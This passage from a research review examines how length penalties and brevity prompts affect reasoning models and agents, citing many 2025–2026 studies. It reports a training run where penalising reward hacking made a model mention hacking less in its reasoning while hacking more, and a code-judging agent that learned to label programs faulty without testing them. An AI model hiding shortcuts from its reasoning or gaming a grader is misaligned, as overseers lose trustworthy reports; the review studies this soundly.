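| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, penalty relative to fixed limits | 8,809 → 4,712 | 68.4% → 66.3% |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, extra weight on the shortest correct answer | 8,809 → 4,716 | 68.4% → 71.3% |
| Wang and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, penalty relative to the group | 7,624 → 5,792 | 55.6% → 60.6% |

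The accuracy gain in the last row came from the reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues also trained the same model without a length penalty, and it reached the same 60.6%, so the penalty neither helped nor hurt. Qwen3-4B reached 69.5% when trained without a penalty, so the group-based penalty lowered its accuracy by about nine points. A study that compares a shortened model only with the original can miss such a loss, because the gain from extra training offsets it.

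The same penalty also shortened the DeepSeek model's answers by only 24%, compared with 66% for Qwen3-4B. This smaller reduction may be why the DeepSeek model kept its accuracy.

Training for shorter answers can reduce accuracy more on easy questions than on hard ones, contrary to what Peng and colleagues' account of difficulty might suggest. Their plain length penalty cut DeepScaleR's answers on GSM8K from 1,700 tokens to 224, and accuracy dropped from 86.9% to 77.2%. On the 2025 AIME, a far harder maths competition, answers shrank only from 8,301 tokens to 6,437, and accuracy dropped from 31.1% to 27.5%. This is probably because nearly all answers to an easy question are right, so they differ mainly in length, and length dominates training. Peng and colleagues' own method also puts the most pressure on easy questions, yet it held GSM8K accuracy at 86.9% with 672 tokens. It limits the advantage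 of a very short answer over a fairly short one, which may matter more than the adjustment for difficulty.

### An optimal length

If a model's answers are too long to begin with, moderate pressure to shorten them should improve accuracy and heavy pressure should reduce it. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) tested this in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* by training the same models many times with different length penalties at different strengths. On many of the maths and programming benchmarks, accuracy rose with average length, then levelled off or fell. Qwen3-4B-Base, for example, scored 24.7% on the 2024 AIME when a penalty held it to about 6,600 tokens, but 19.5% with no penalty, when it used over 12,000. Without a penalty, the smaller Qwen3-1.7B matched or slightly beat its best penalised version.

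The researchers also sampled many answers to each question and looked at the most common one. This answer kept getting better with length, even where the average accuracy of single answers had stopped rising. The two measures can diverge like this:

| Policy | Question A | Question B | Average accuracy | Most common answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium length | 9 of 10 right | 3 of 10 right, 5 share one wrong answer | 60% | 1 of 2 |
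| Long | 5 of 10 right, the rest all different | 5 of 10 right, the rest all different | 50% | 2 of 2 |

In this invented case, the long policy would do better if its answers were put to a vote, but the medium policy would do better on a single answer. An agent usually writes one reasoning trace and acts on it, so the average accuracy of single answers matters more for agents. Long reasoning seems to lead the model to the right answer on more questions, but also to give it more chances to abandon that answer.

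Nohara and colleagues limited answers to 16,000 tokens in training, not far above the average for the policies with the longest answers. If the same limit applied in testing, some of the decline could come from answers that were cut off.

Wang and colleagues tracked how the correlation between length and correctness among answers to the same question changed during training. At first it was negative, meaning that shorter answers were more often right. As a length penalty took effect, the correlation moved toward zero. They conclude that a penalty first removes redundant text and then starts to remove reasoning the model needs. Stronger penalties shortened answers faster but lost more accuracy for the same reduction in length.

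Wang and colleagues propose that a negative correlation marks a model that overthinks and a positive one a model that underthinks. This is too simple, since a long answer may go wrong because the attempt ran into trouble, as in the comparisons of answers to the same question, and cutting the text wouldn't fix that. In their own runs, accuracy was already falling while the correlation was still negative and rising toward zero, so a negative correlation doesn't guarantee that further shortening is safe. They acknowledge that the measure averages over a whole batch and can't identify whether a particular step is redundant.

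### What separates the successes from the failures

The percentage of text removed is a poor guide to how much accuracy a model loses. Liu and colleagues removed over 70% without reducing accuracy, while Xie and colleagues removed 63% and lost a third of the model's accuracy. But the first model started with long traces full of backtracking and could still use up to 4,000 tokens after the cut. The second started with only 78 tokens, about the length of a short paragraph, so there was much less text it could do without.

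Yet 29 tokens can be enough for these problems. Xie and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on worked solutions that contained little besides equations. It then averaged 25 tokens on GSM8K and got 52.8% right, nearly the same as with full sentences. The penalised model wrote slightly more but scored 17 points lower. The equation-only solutions left out the words but kept the calculations, as did the multiplication traces that Zhu and colleagues stripped of their prose. Training with the penalty favoured shorter text but gave the model no examples of what to keep. The model may have dropped some of the calculations too, which could explain its lower accuracy.

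The Qwen3-4B results show the same thing at a larger scale. The model trained on a penalty with fixed limits scored 66.3%, and the one trained to favour its shortest correct answers scored 71.3%, although their answers were almost the same length on average. The second method favours a short answer only if it is correct. When Wang and colleagues let short wrong answers count as well, the model's answers became longer and slightly less accurate.

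Xie and colleagues also tested directly which parts of a trace a model can do without, by replacing stretches of Qwen3-4B's reasoning with a single vector each. Accuracy on a version of GSM8K with larger numbers dropped from 54.7% to 17.3% when they chose the stretches at random, but only to 51.8% when they left every number as text. Part of the difference comes from how much they compressed, since traces on that benchmark kept about 30% of their original length with random stretches and about 80% with the numbers left as text.

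The training algorithm matters too, but it is hard to say how much. Liu and colleagues claim that it matters more than the design of the penalty. The plain penalties that failed in the table were used with ordinary GRPO, which has the faults Liu and colleagues repaired, so those failures don't refute their claim. But Wang and colleagues also used GRPO and kept accuracy high by changing what they rewarded, so repairing the algorithm isn't the only way to preserve accuracy.

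A good algorithm does not make up for poor training data. Liu and colleagues note that training proprietary models on small academic datasets often lowers their accuracy, and that length penalties make this worse. In one such case, their method cut length by 55% but lost accuracy on some tasks. Merging the new weights with the original ones restored the lost accuracy, but the reduction in length fell to 47%.

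Length penalties therefore do the least harm when a model starts with redundant text, the reward favours short answers only if they are correct, and training stops before the redundancy runs out. The second condition is hard to meet for a long-running agent. A maths answer can be marked right or wrong as soon as it ends, whereas a note about the server's clock may become useful only 80 turns later, if at all. A reward based on the immediate result of each piece of text would penalise the note as padding.

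### Pressure on what the reasoning says

A penalty can also affect the content of the reasoning, sometimes by accident. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for reward hacking also affected the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning a high score through a shortcut the developers didn't intend, such as writing code that only satisfies the tests.

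*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a passage from the report saying that the model's use of words related to hacking fell by 61% over the run, while features typical of hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of hacks that went unmentioned in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the grader, the model kept mentioning hacking about as often, which is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning text caused the change.

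The text changed more than the behaviour did, and in the opposite direction. Unlike that training pressure, a length penalty doesn't single out any topic, but it also acts on the text, so a model may stop mentioning something it still does. If an agent trained to be brief no longer mentions checking the server's clock, it may have stopped checking, or it may still check without saying so. Its tool calls would show whether it still checks, but its reasoning trace can't.

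## Do models trained to be brief do worse over many turns?

Under a length penalty, a model answering a maths question can only shorten its one answer, but an agent can either write less on each turn or take fewer turns. A penalty on total tokens rewards both kinds of saving equally, so it can train the agent to skip searches or test runs as well as to cut padding.

### What a penalty on a whole run can remove

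Suppose the agent repairing the login writes 500 tokens on each of its five turns, 400 of them reasoning. Cutting its reasoning by a quarter would save 500 tokens over the run, and so would skipping the turn that runs the tests. Suppose also that a successful run earns a reward of 1 minus 0.0001 per token, a failed run earns nothing, and running the tests raises the success rate from 90% to 95%. The average reward is 0.95 × 0.75 = 0.7125 with the tests and 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72 without them, so training would favour skipping the tests.

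Training can also penalise turns without an explicit length penalty. Reinforcement learning often discounts rewards, multiplying them by a factor γ for each turn between an action and the reward that follows. At γ = 0.95, the first turn of a successful run gets 0.95⁷, or 70%, of the credit for the final success if the run takes 8 turns, but only 0.95¹⁵, or 46%, if it takes 16. *ProCredit* (2026) shows that each extra turn reduces the credit earlier turns get for later rewards, here by 5%, whether or not the extra turn is useful. In its experiments, discounting led agents to take fewer turns, and they lost accuracy mainly on medium and hard tasks, because easy tasks already needed few turns and left little to cut.

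Some penalties are gentler on long runs. *FrogNano* (2026), which describes a 4-billion-parameter coding agent, reduces the reward only for successful runs, and on a logarithmic scale. A run of n tokens with a free allowance of N tokens earns

R = 1 − α·ln(n/N) when n is above N.

An extra 1,000-token check then lowers the reward by about 0.1α in a 10,000-token run, but only 0.01α in a 100,000-token run. Ruan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon RL Needs Muon*, instead penalise long responses on individual turns, with the full penalty above 2,048 tokens. This discourages long responses but not long runs. Their coding agents succeeded more often in training than the baselines, but the researchers also changed several other things, so the penalty's contribution is unclear.

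Cutting turns is risky because an agent gets new information only by acting. *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025) found that, for a given total number of tokens, agents did better with more steps than with longer reasoning at each step. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) attributes most of the benefit of multi-turn training to carrying out long tasks and recovering from errors, rather than to better individual actions. The benefit can shrink or reverse when agents have few turns. A penalty that removes turns could therefore undo some of the gains from the rest of the training.

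Thinking less can also make a run longer. In *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026), Google's Gemma model averaged 18.0 turns per task on one workload with thinking on and 108.8 with it off. With thinking off, the number of turns varied widely between tasks, with a standard deviation of 178.7. The working-memory hypothesis predicts longer runs when thinking is off, but switching reasoning off is a much larger change than training a model to reason briefly.

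### Search agents that stop too soon

Wan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Length-Scaling Tax with Online Distillation*, report the clearest case of harm. They trained Qwen3-8B to answer research questions by searching, then tested it on the BrowseComp-Plus benchmark. Each run could last up to 48 turns. They compared ordinary reinforcement learning with a version that penalized length more heavily on easier questions, and with three versions of a distillation method.

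Distillation trains one model to imitate another. Here, the model imitated a running average of its own earlier versions, but only on questions it got right on every attempt. On the rest, it trained by ordinary reinforcement learning.

In ordinary training, questions that the model always gets right stop affecting the weights, but harder questions still do, and training on them tends to lengthen the answers to easy questions too. The method keeps these easy answers short by having the model imitate an earlier version of itself, without discouraging long work on hard questions.

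The token counts in the table cover everything the model wrote during a run, but not the search results it read. The three distillation variants differ in how they measure the gap between the model and an earlier version of it.

| Training | Success | Turns | Tokens, easy questions | Tokens, hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 29.50% | 5.41 | 3,532 | 4,065 |
| With length penalty | 22.58% | 4.66 | 2,708 | 3,426 |
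| Distillation A | 30.72% | 5.24 | 2,706 | 4,252 |
| Distillation B | 29.60% | 4.93 | 2,147 | 4,035 |
| Distillation C | 31.65% | 5.66 | 2,715 | 4,140 |

The length penalty and distillation A shortened runs on easy questions to almost exactly the same length. But the penalty also shortened runs on hard questions by 16%, even though it was designed to put less pressure on them, and the success rate was eight points lower than with distillation A. This fits the idea that the model needed the text and searches that the penalty removed on hard questions.

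The penalty reduced turns by 14%, so most of the token saving seems to have come from ending searches sooner rather than writing more tersely. Fewer turns aren't always harmful, since Distillation B used 9% fewer than ordinary training and had the same success rate. Wan and colleagues' result is therefore good evidence that a poorly targeted penalty hurts performance, but weak evidence that brevity itself does.

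### When a helpful penalty goes too far

In *Beyond the Verdict*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter agent called Arbiter to judge solutions to programming-contest problems. Arbiter can run code before deciding whether a solution is correct. If it decides the solution is wrong, it must also produce an input that makes the solution fail.

Without a length penalty, Arbiter's median response grew from 22,600 to 29,500 tokens over 50 training steps. The system aborted 26.6% of attempts, up from 13.6%, nearly always because they ran out of time. The median number of turns stayed at nine, so the agent wrote more on each turn.

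In another run, with a penalty active at every step, the median length fell from 25,900 tokens to 17,200. The agent then found a failing input for 62.3% of the faulty programs, its best result in that run. When the median reached 12,900 tokens, only 1.1% of attempts were aborted, but the agent's success rate had dropped to 59.1%. Deng and colleagues conclude that the penalty helped while it was removing timeouts, and that further shortening coincided with weaker verification.

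As the median length fell from 17,200 to 12,900 tokens, the median number of turns fell from 10 to 7. Dividing median length by median turns gives about 1,720 tokens per turn before and 1,840 after, so the agent was taking fewer turns rather than writing less on each one. The decline is only 3.2 points between two stages of a single run, but it is what one would expect if the penalty had started to remove useful tests.

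Safeguards already limited the penalty to unusually long, high-scoring attempts at problems where at least a quarter of the attempts shared the top score. For the final version of Arbiter, the researchers alternated phases with and without the penalty.

Another of their experiments shows that an agent can stop checking for reasons unrelated to length. When they rewarded only the verdict, not the failing input, the average number of tool calls per attempt dropped from 4.9 to below one. Since 85% of the training programs were faulty, the agent could earn a high reward by calling nearly every program faulty without testing it.

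The way in which training limits reasoning matters too. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *T²PO*, compared several approaches on WebShop, a simulated online shop, using a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model:

| Training | Success |
|---|---|
| Baseline without a limit on reasoning | 73.83% |
| Reward for shorter responses | 65.87% |
| Fixed limit on thinking | 79.21% |
| Full T²PO method | 81.64% |

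T²PO ends the model's thinking once its uncertainty about the next token stops changing much, and it regenerates turns that are too similar to the previous one. Agents using it completed tasks in about 25% fewer turns during training. Their success rate fell to 73.27% without the early end to thinking. So the agents did better with less thinking when the model's uncertainty, rather than a general preference for short text, determined where to stop. But they could see only their most recent turns, so we can't tell from this experiment whether brief reasoning would hurt their memory over a longer session.

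### Half the turns, nearly the same success

The strongest evidence that a brief agent can stay on track comes from Xiaomi. In *Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization*, Li, Duo and colleagues (2026) trained the company's 309-billion-parameter model, MiMo-V2-Flash. They penalized a response only if it was longer than the median for its problem and the model had solved that problem on every attempt.

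After 100 training steps on coding tasks, they tested the agent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per run | 105,000 | 34,200 |
| Turns per run | 96 | 46 |
| Success | 72.1% | 70.3% |

The drop in success is nine tasks out of 500, which could easily be chance. Even if real, it is small compared with a 67% cut in tokens and a 52% cut in turns.

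These sessions are also long enough for forgetting to matter. The training shortened the agent's turns by about a third, from about 1,090 tokens to 740. Its runs became half as long, whereas they should have become longer if the missing text had been serving as working memory.

The result doesn't rule out some loss of memory. Although the penalty didn't count turns, every turn adds tokens, so the model could avoid the penalty partly by taking fewer turns. Li and colleagues don't report which kinds of turns disappeared. Many may have been redundant checks, but some may have protected against mistakes that the benchmark's tests don't cover.

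Their method also fails if training continues too long. In maths experiments, every version they tested eventually collapsed and gave wrong answers with no reasoning. Li and colleagues explain that the penalty applied only to problems the model always solved, so the model could avoid the penalty by failing a problem. They therefore recommend stopping training as soon as accuracy starts a sustained decline. Before the collapse, accuracy in one maths experiment fell gradually as answers got shorter. It was 0.3 points lower when answers were 18.8% shorter, and 2.7 points lower when they were 37.5% shorter.

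### Brevity carries over to other tasks

A model that learns to be brief on one kind of task tends to become brief on others. Li and colleagues also trained MiMo-V2-Flash for 80 steps on maths, code and logic problems that involved no tools. When they then tested it as a coding agent with thinking mode off, its average run on SWE-bench Verified fell from 110 turns to 96, and its success rate went from 73.4% to 72.3%.

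The effect also works in the other direction. The model they trained as a coding agent gave 44% shorter answers to the science questions in GPQA-Diamond, and its accuracy went from 83.3% to 84.5%. On the 2025 AIME, its answers were 25% shorter and accuracy went from 86.5% to 85.3%.

In *HMPO*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) found similar transfer in Qwen3.5 models with 9 to 122 billion parameters. They trained the models only on maths but tested them on code, science and following instructions as well. The models wrote 19% to 46% less overall, and average accuracy fell by no more than 0.7 points.

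A model trained to be brief may score higher on other tasks because its shorter answers are more likely to fit within a test's length limit. In an earlier experiment, Li and colleagues trained a smaller model to be brief on maths, and its score on a coding benchmark rose by 3.7 points. They attribute the rise to programs that had been cut off and now fit within the limit, rather than to better reasoning.

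Transfer reduces the resources needed for training, but a model that learns brevity on maths may also be brief in a long debugging session, where it could omit findings it needs later. The small drop on SWE-bench Verified is little evidence of this, though success rates alone might not reveal it.

The text that remains may also be denser. Li and colleagues observed that penalised models write phrases such as "cosine even, sine odd" instead of full sentences. Such notes still record the finding, so an agent that wrote "clock fine" would not need to check the clock again.

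### When better agents simply write less

Shorter output can also be a by-product of better training. Nanbeige4.2-3B is a small model from the recruitment company Boss Zhipin. *Nanbeige 4.2-3B* (2026) reports how its results on PinchBench-V2, a benchmark of agent tasks, changed over two stages of training:

| Checkpoint | Accuracy | Average tokens | Badly formatted or too long |
|---|---|---|---|
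| Before both stages | 55.89% | 20,515 | 5.44% |
| After training with thinking on | 71.14% | 13,098 | 8.16% |
| After further training, mainly with thinking off | 75.49% | 11,808 | 2.72% |

The model became 42% briefer while its accuracy rose by almost 20 points. But both stages came before the lab introduced its length penalty. Both stages used a reward model that scored the overall quality of a response, favouring correct, well-formatted answers and marking down repetition. Such scoring could reduce length and improve accuracy without either causing the other.

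The lab argues that many agents fail because they get stuck in loops, produce malformed output or don't stop when they should. Fixing these faults probably helped, but it can't explain most of the improvement on PinchBench-V2. The share of badly formatted or overlong outputs fell by less than three points overall, and rose during the stage with the largest gain in accuracy.

The finished model also outperforms some larger ones on agent tasks, but this is even weaker evidence that brevity helps, because its architecture and other training could also explain the result. Boss Zhipin pretrained it on 28 trillion tokens and used an architecture that runs the text through the same layers twice. In the last stage of supervised training, 68.9% of the tokens the model learned to produce came from agent tasks. After the length-penalty stage, Boss Zhipin trained it further as an agent with reinforcement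 learning, rewarding useful actions as well as the final result.

Other agents have learned to use fewer tokens by training on examples of long tasks. In *daVinci-Agency* (2026), this training reduced average token use on SWE-bench by 113,600 for GLM-4.6 and by 288,800 for Qwen3-32B. Tool use fell by up to 25.8%. An agent that makes fewer mistakes needs fewer tokens, so successful runs can be shorter even if brevity doesn't contribute to their success.

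*Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026) reports a similar pattern in conversations where an agent pursues a goal, such as getting the other person to donate. A method called TMI reduced reasoning per decision by 42.0% to 81.5%, depending on the model and setting. With a Qwen model, the donation score rose from 0.68 to 0.76, and scores in two other settings also improved. TMI keeps earlier reasoning available, so the agent may not have needed to write it again. Keeping the reasoning without the rest of TMI didn't improve any of the three scores.

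Limiting length during training may also hurt a strong model. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that removing a length constraint from training improved the model's results. This finding is about performance in general rather than long agent sessions.

### How long the sessions were

Most of these experiments used short sessions. The search agents averaged about five turns, Arbiter's median was seven to ten, and one of the conversation settings was fixed at five. Only Xiaomi's coding agent, which averaged between 46 and 110 turns, had sessions close to the length at which people worry about agents losing coherence.

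*Doing More with Less Tokens* (2026) notes that developers have mainly used token-saving reinforcement learning for simple agent tasks, such as web search and questions that require several lookups. Many studies of compression don't test agents thoroughly. Zheng and colleagues, for example, acknowledge that they evaluated HMPO on single-turn problems and took only a preliminary look at agents. They warn that a length budget that suits a self-contained problem may be too small for an agent, which must also plan tool calls, keep track of intermediate results and recover from failed actions.

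If written reasoning serves as working memory, a brief model should fall further behind a verbose one as sessions get longer. Testing this requires brief and verbose versions of the same model and tasks of several lengths. The closest experiment is in *Think Right* (2025), which presents a training method called TRAAC. TRAAC removes reasoning steps that receive little attention when the model finishes thinking, and removes more of them on easier problems.

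The researchers used MINT, a benchmark of coding, decision-making and reasoning tasks with tools, to compare the original Qwen3-4B with a version trained with TRAAC. They limited the models to between one and five turns.

| Turn limit | Original model | Brief model | Average length, original | Average length, brief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.92% | 47.27% | 500 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
| 2 | 57.34% | 57.00% | 2,400 tokens | 1,400 tokens |
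| 3 | 60.75% | 62.12% | 2,900 tokens | 1,700 tokens |
| 4 | 63.82% | 64.51% | 3,200 tokens | 1,800 tokens |
| 5 | 64.51% | 67.06% | 3,600 tokens | 1,900 tokens |

The paper reports an average gain of 8.12 points, but almost all of it comes from the one-turn limit, where the "brief" model wrote more. With limits of two to five turns, the brief model led by an average of only 1.1 points. Within that range, its lead was largest at five turns, so it showed no sign of falling behind as the number of turns grew.

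Five turns is far too few to test memory over a long session. TRAAC also rewarded correct answers, and the gain from that extra training could hide some harm from shorter reasoning.

No published study appears to compare matched brief and verbose models as sessions grow beyond these five turns. Xiaomi's experiment shows that a large cut in text need not cause a large drop in success on tasks of about a hundred turns. But Xiaomi reports only one average across all the tasks, so the loss could be concentrated in the longest ones.

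Measuring success and the number of turns wouldn't settle the question either. In the search and code-judging experiments, the agents that did worse also took fewer turns, which looks more like stopping early than like forgetting and repeating work. But a length penalty discourages an agent from searching again for a finding it has lost. An agent that had forgotten something might therefore guess or give up, and its run would look efficient until someone checked the final answer against its earlier findings.

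## What happens when an agent is told to write less or think more?

Developers can add or delete a line in a prompt within minutes, but undoing a length penalty requires restoring older weights or retraining. Prompts also allow a cleaner comparison, because the same model runs with and without the instruction.

### Twenty-five words between tool calls

The best-known case is Anthropic's instruction to limit text between tool calls to 25 words and most final responses to 100 words. Anthropic added it to Claude Code on April 16, 2026, after several weeks of testing had shown no loss in the evaluations it ran. While investigating users' complaints, its engineers removed individual lines from the system prompt and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop with the instruction in place for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic deleted the instruction on April 20.

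Anthropic doesn't name the evaluation or give its size, so it is hard to tell how much of the drop was chance. If it had 500 tasks and the agent usually solved 70% of them, a three-point drop would be 15 tasks, and two runs of the same agent could differ by that many. The engineers also searched many evaluations for a problem, which made it more likely that one would show a drop by chance. But the drop appeared in two models, which makes chance a less convincing explanation.

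Even a real drop wouldn't show that the agents became less coherent over time, because Anthropic doesn't report whether the harm grew with session length. The instruction also set two limits, and the one on final responses could have caused the drop. For example, a summary that left out something important would score lower on an evaluation that grades the closing answer. Anthropic also says the instruction hurt coding quality in combination with other prompt changes.

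Neither limit applied to the reasoning trace, so the agent could still record its findings there at any length. The instruction may have shortened the trace indirectly, since Anthropic's *Steering thinking* explains that prompts can influence whether Claude thinks on a given turn. Anthropic didn't publish trace lengths with and without the instruction, so we can't tell whether this happened.

### A lower default effort

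Six weeks earlier, on March 4, Anthropic had lowered Claude Code's default effort from high to medium. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In Anthropic's own tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results on most tasks but was much faster.

Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic added notices and a selector to show users they could change the setting, but most stayed on medium. Anthropic restored the higher default on April 7. In the 12 days before that, the bug that deleted earlier reasoning was also affecting some sessions, so it may have caused some of the complaints.

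Hallie suggests a way to tell whether Claude failed because of low effort or a lack of ability. If Claude skipped a file, didn't run the tests or gave up on a change partway through, she recommends raising the effort. If it had all the relevant information, clearly tried and still failed, she recommends a more capable model. At lower effort, Claude also tends to ask the user for information instead of using tokens to find it.

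The reversal in April doesn't show that medium effort is too low in general. Anthropic's current documentation lists medium as the default for Claude Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. The same level can produce different amounts of thinking in different models, and Claude Fable 5 at lower effort often performs better than earlier models do at the second-highest level.

### Caveman answers

Some users ask models to write like a caveman, dropping grammar but keeping the content. In *CAVEWOMAN*, Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt (2026) tested this style on eight models and five sets of questions: the word problems in GSM8K and four sets of yes/no or multiple-choice questions. In one condition they stripped words from the question, and in the other they left it unchanged and told the model to answer in a reduced style.

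The mildest style, "telegraphic", drops words such as "the", "of", "and" and "must". The next keeps only nouns, verbs and numbers, and a third drops the verbs too. The most extreme leaves only the answer. The table shows how shortening the responses affected accuracy on GSM8K for six of the models.

| Model | Full sentences | Telegraphic | Nouns, verbs and numbers | Answer alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
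| GPT-5.4 | 96.9% | 96.3% | 96.7% | 69.2% |
| GPT-4o | 91.5% | 95.6% | 93.4% | 57.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.1% | 97.4% | 97.3% | 38.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 95.1% | 95.9% | 90.8% | 12.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 82.4% | 72.3% | 46.9% | 23.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.5% | 11.4% | 2.7% | 1.1% |

The commercial models' accuracy barely fell when they wrote in a telegraphic style that dropped the grammar, but it fell much more when they also had to leave out their working. The two small Qwen models lost accuracy with the telegraphic style alone. This matches the finding from single answers that weaker models gain more from a fuller explanation.

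On three of the other four question sets, telegraphic answers changed the accuracy of GPT-5.4 and the two Claude models by at most 1.2 points. There were some large gains on the fourth, MMLU-STEM, but they were partly due to how answers were scored. Gemma-4-E4B appeared to improve by 35 points, largely because the scoring program could find an answer in 88% of its telegraphic responses but only 49% of its full ones.

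An awkward writing style can also hurt accuracy more than brevity does. On ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 96.9% when it wrote in full sentences, 95.2% when it gave only the answer, and 48.9% when it could use only nouns and numbers. The nouns-and-numbers style allows more text than the answer alone, so its awkwardness must account for much of the drop.

Telling GPT-4o and the two Claude models to answer telegraphically cut their average cost per question by a factor of 1.4 to 2.4. GPT-5.4 became cheaper on only two of the five question sets, because most of its billed output is hidden reasoning, which the instruction didn't reliably shorten. The distilled DeepSeek-R1 model's reasoning trace counted toward its output cap, which fell from 400 tokens for full sentences to 20 for the answer alone. The model's GSM8K accuracy fell from 51.3% to 0.3%, probably because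 the cap cut off its reasoning.

Stripping words from the questions saved about 15 tokens per question, but GPT-5.4 and the Claude models wrote 10 to 18 more tokens in reply, which raised their costs by 3% to 15%. Accuracy usually fell as well. GPT-4o dropped from 89.8% to 74.4% on GSM8K, and GPT-5.4 from 90.5% to 56.1% on ARC-Easy.

That result may matter more to an agent, which has to work from its own notes, than to someone asking a single question. An agent that compresses its notes too much could save tokens while writing them and then misread them later. But a program chose which words to strip from these questions, whereas an agent can keep the small words that matter. The questions were also short and independent, so Adeyemi and colleagues couldn't test whether a model can work from its own compressed notes.

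### Caveman prompts in teams of agents

In *Long Live the Librarian!*, Cho, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested the caveman style on longer tasks. They used HyperAgent and BOAD, two systems in which a coordinating agent assigns parts of a software repair to other agents. Adding caveman instructions to every agent's system prompt shortened the visible text but left the thinking intact.

The researchers ran both systems on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified with two Qwen3.6 models. They also tested the caveman prompt together with the Librarian, an agent they invented that handles all code searches and remembers earlier ones for the rest of the task. The arrows show the effect of adding the prompt.

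| System and model | Success | Output tokens per task | Success with the Librarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| HyperAgent, 35B | 66.0% → 66.2% | 48,500 → 37,700 | 67.2% → 66.2% |
| BOAD, 35B | 69.8% → 68.4% | 28,500 → 24,700 | 71.6% → 70.4% |
| HyperAgent, 27B | 69.8% → 68.0% | 35,400 → 21,900 | 72.0% → 67.6% |
| BOAD, 27B | 71.8% → 70.2% | 24,300 → 17,500 | 71.8% → 71.4% |

Without the Librarian, the prompt cut output by 13% to 38%, and the success rate fell by 1.4 to 1.8 percentage points (seven to nine tasks) in three of the four settings. A small real loss seems likely, because success fell in seven of the eight comparisons and the average change across all eight was a drop of about 1.5 points. Any one of these drops could still be due to chance.

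Cho and colleagues found that the caveman prompt reduced the energy used by the graphics processors, most of which goes into generating output. They split the tasks into four groups by how large the context grew when a single agent attempted them, and energy use fell in every group for both systems and both models. If terse agents had forgotten what they had found, they should have used more energy redoing work, especially on the hardest tasks.

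In three of the four settings, however, the energy saving shrank as tasks got harder. With HyperAgent and the 35B model, the prompt cut energy use by 58% on tasks with the smallest contexts and by 11% on those with the largest. Repeated work could explain some of the decline, but harder tasks may also involve more thinking and code, which the prompt wasn't meant to shorten.

Unlike a single agent, a team of agents also depends on the visible text its members pass to each other. When HyperAgent's code-searching agent finishes, the coordinator receives its answer but not its reasoning. If a terse answer omits a detail, the coordinator doesn't have it, even if it is still in the searching agent's trace. This could explain a small drop in success even if no agent forgets its own work.

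### Agents that think more and tell users less

The same problem can arise between an agent and its user. *Thinking Makes LLM Agents Introverted* (Li, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models as customer-service agents in a shop, airline agents and phone assistants. In one version, the agent had to call a "think" function before every reply or other tool call, and in another, it had to begin each step with a written thought. A language model played the customer in the shop and airline tasks.

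The table shows the results for five models with the think function. The shop and airline columns show the share of tasks completed, and the phone column shows how closely the agent's actions matched the expected ones. A long reply has at least 150 tokens.

| Model | Shop | Airline | Phone | Long replies per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75.2% → 73.2% | 50% → 42% | 67.3% → 61.2% | 3.09 → 3.04 |
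| GPT-4.1 | 69.0% → 68.1% | 58% → 52% | 69.2% → 68.9% | 0.23 → 0.08 |
| GPT-4o | 64.0% → 57.9% | 44% → 42% | 66.5% → 66.4% | 0.64 → 0.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.8% → 37.4% | 58% → 20% | 48.0% → 28.9% | 0.42 → 0.34 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 73.0% → 66.4% | 54.2% → 58% | 69.4% → 69.2% | 1.24 → 0.40 |

Forced thinking lowered nearly every score, though a two-point difference on the airline test is only one task out of 50. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro already reason before they act, so the function gave them a second round of thinking.

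Li and colleagues then broke the agents' replies into single statements and sorted them into information and requests for the user. Nearly all the models gave less information when they had to think. In one shop task, a customer wanted to return several items and cancel a garden hose she had just ordered. The shop could cancel only the whole order, which included other things she wanted. Without forced thinking, the agent told her this and she kept the order. When forced to think, the agent asked her to confirm the cancellation without mentioning the other items, and she agreed.

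The researchers describe this as a failure to share information, but the agent's thoughts didn't mention the restriction either. The agent may never have noticed the problem, in which case the thinking itself was poor. The researchers also picked this case because the thinking agent failed and the other one succeeded, so it shows one way forced thinking can go wrong but not how often it does.

Shorter replies can't explain all the results. Gemini had by far the largest drops, but it wrote almost as many long replies as before. DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote only a third as many long replies and still did better on the airline tasks. Something else must have gone wrong for Gemini, perhaps in how it handled the compulsory function.

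Li and colleagues also tested a prompt that told agents to keep users informed. It raised scores by up to 2.9 points on the shop tasks and 4 points on the airline tasks, which is evidence that telling users more helps. But they tested it on agents without forced thinking, so we don't know whether the prompt would repair the harm from forced thinking.

### Thinking only about the next step

The instruction in Li and colleagues' experiment told agents to "think about your next step". Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, argue that this kind of thinking is the reason agents fail on long tasks. They model step-by-step reasoning as a rule that gives each possible action a score and takes the best one:

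chosen action = the action a with the highest score u(s, a) in the current situation s.

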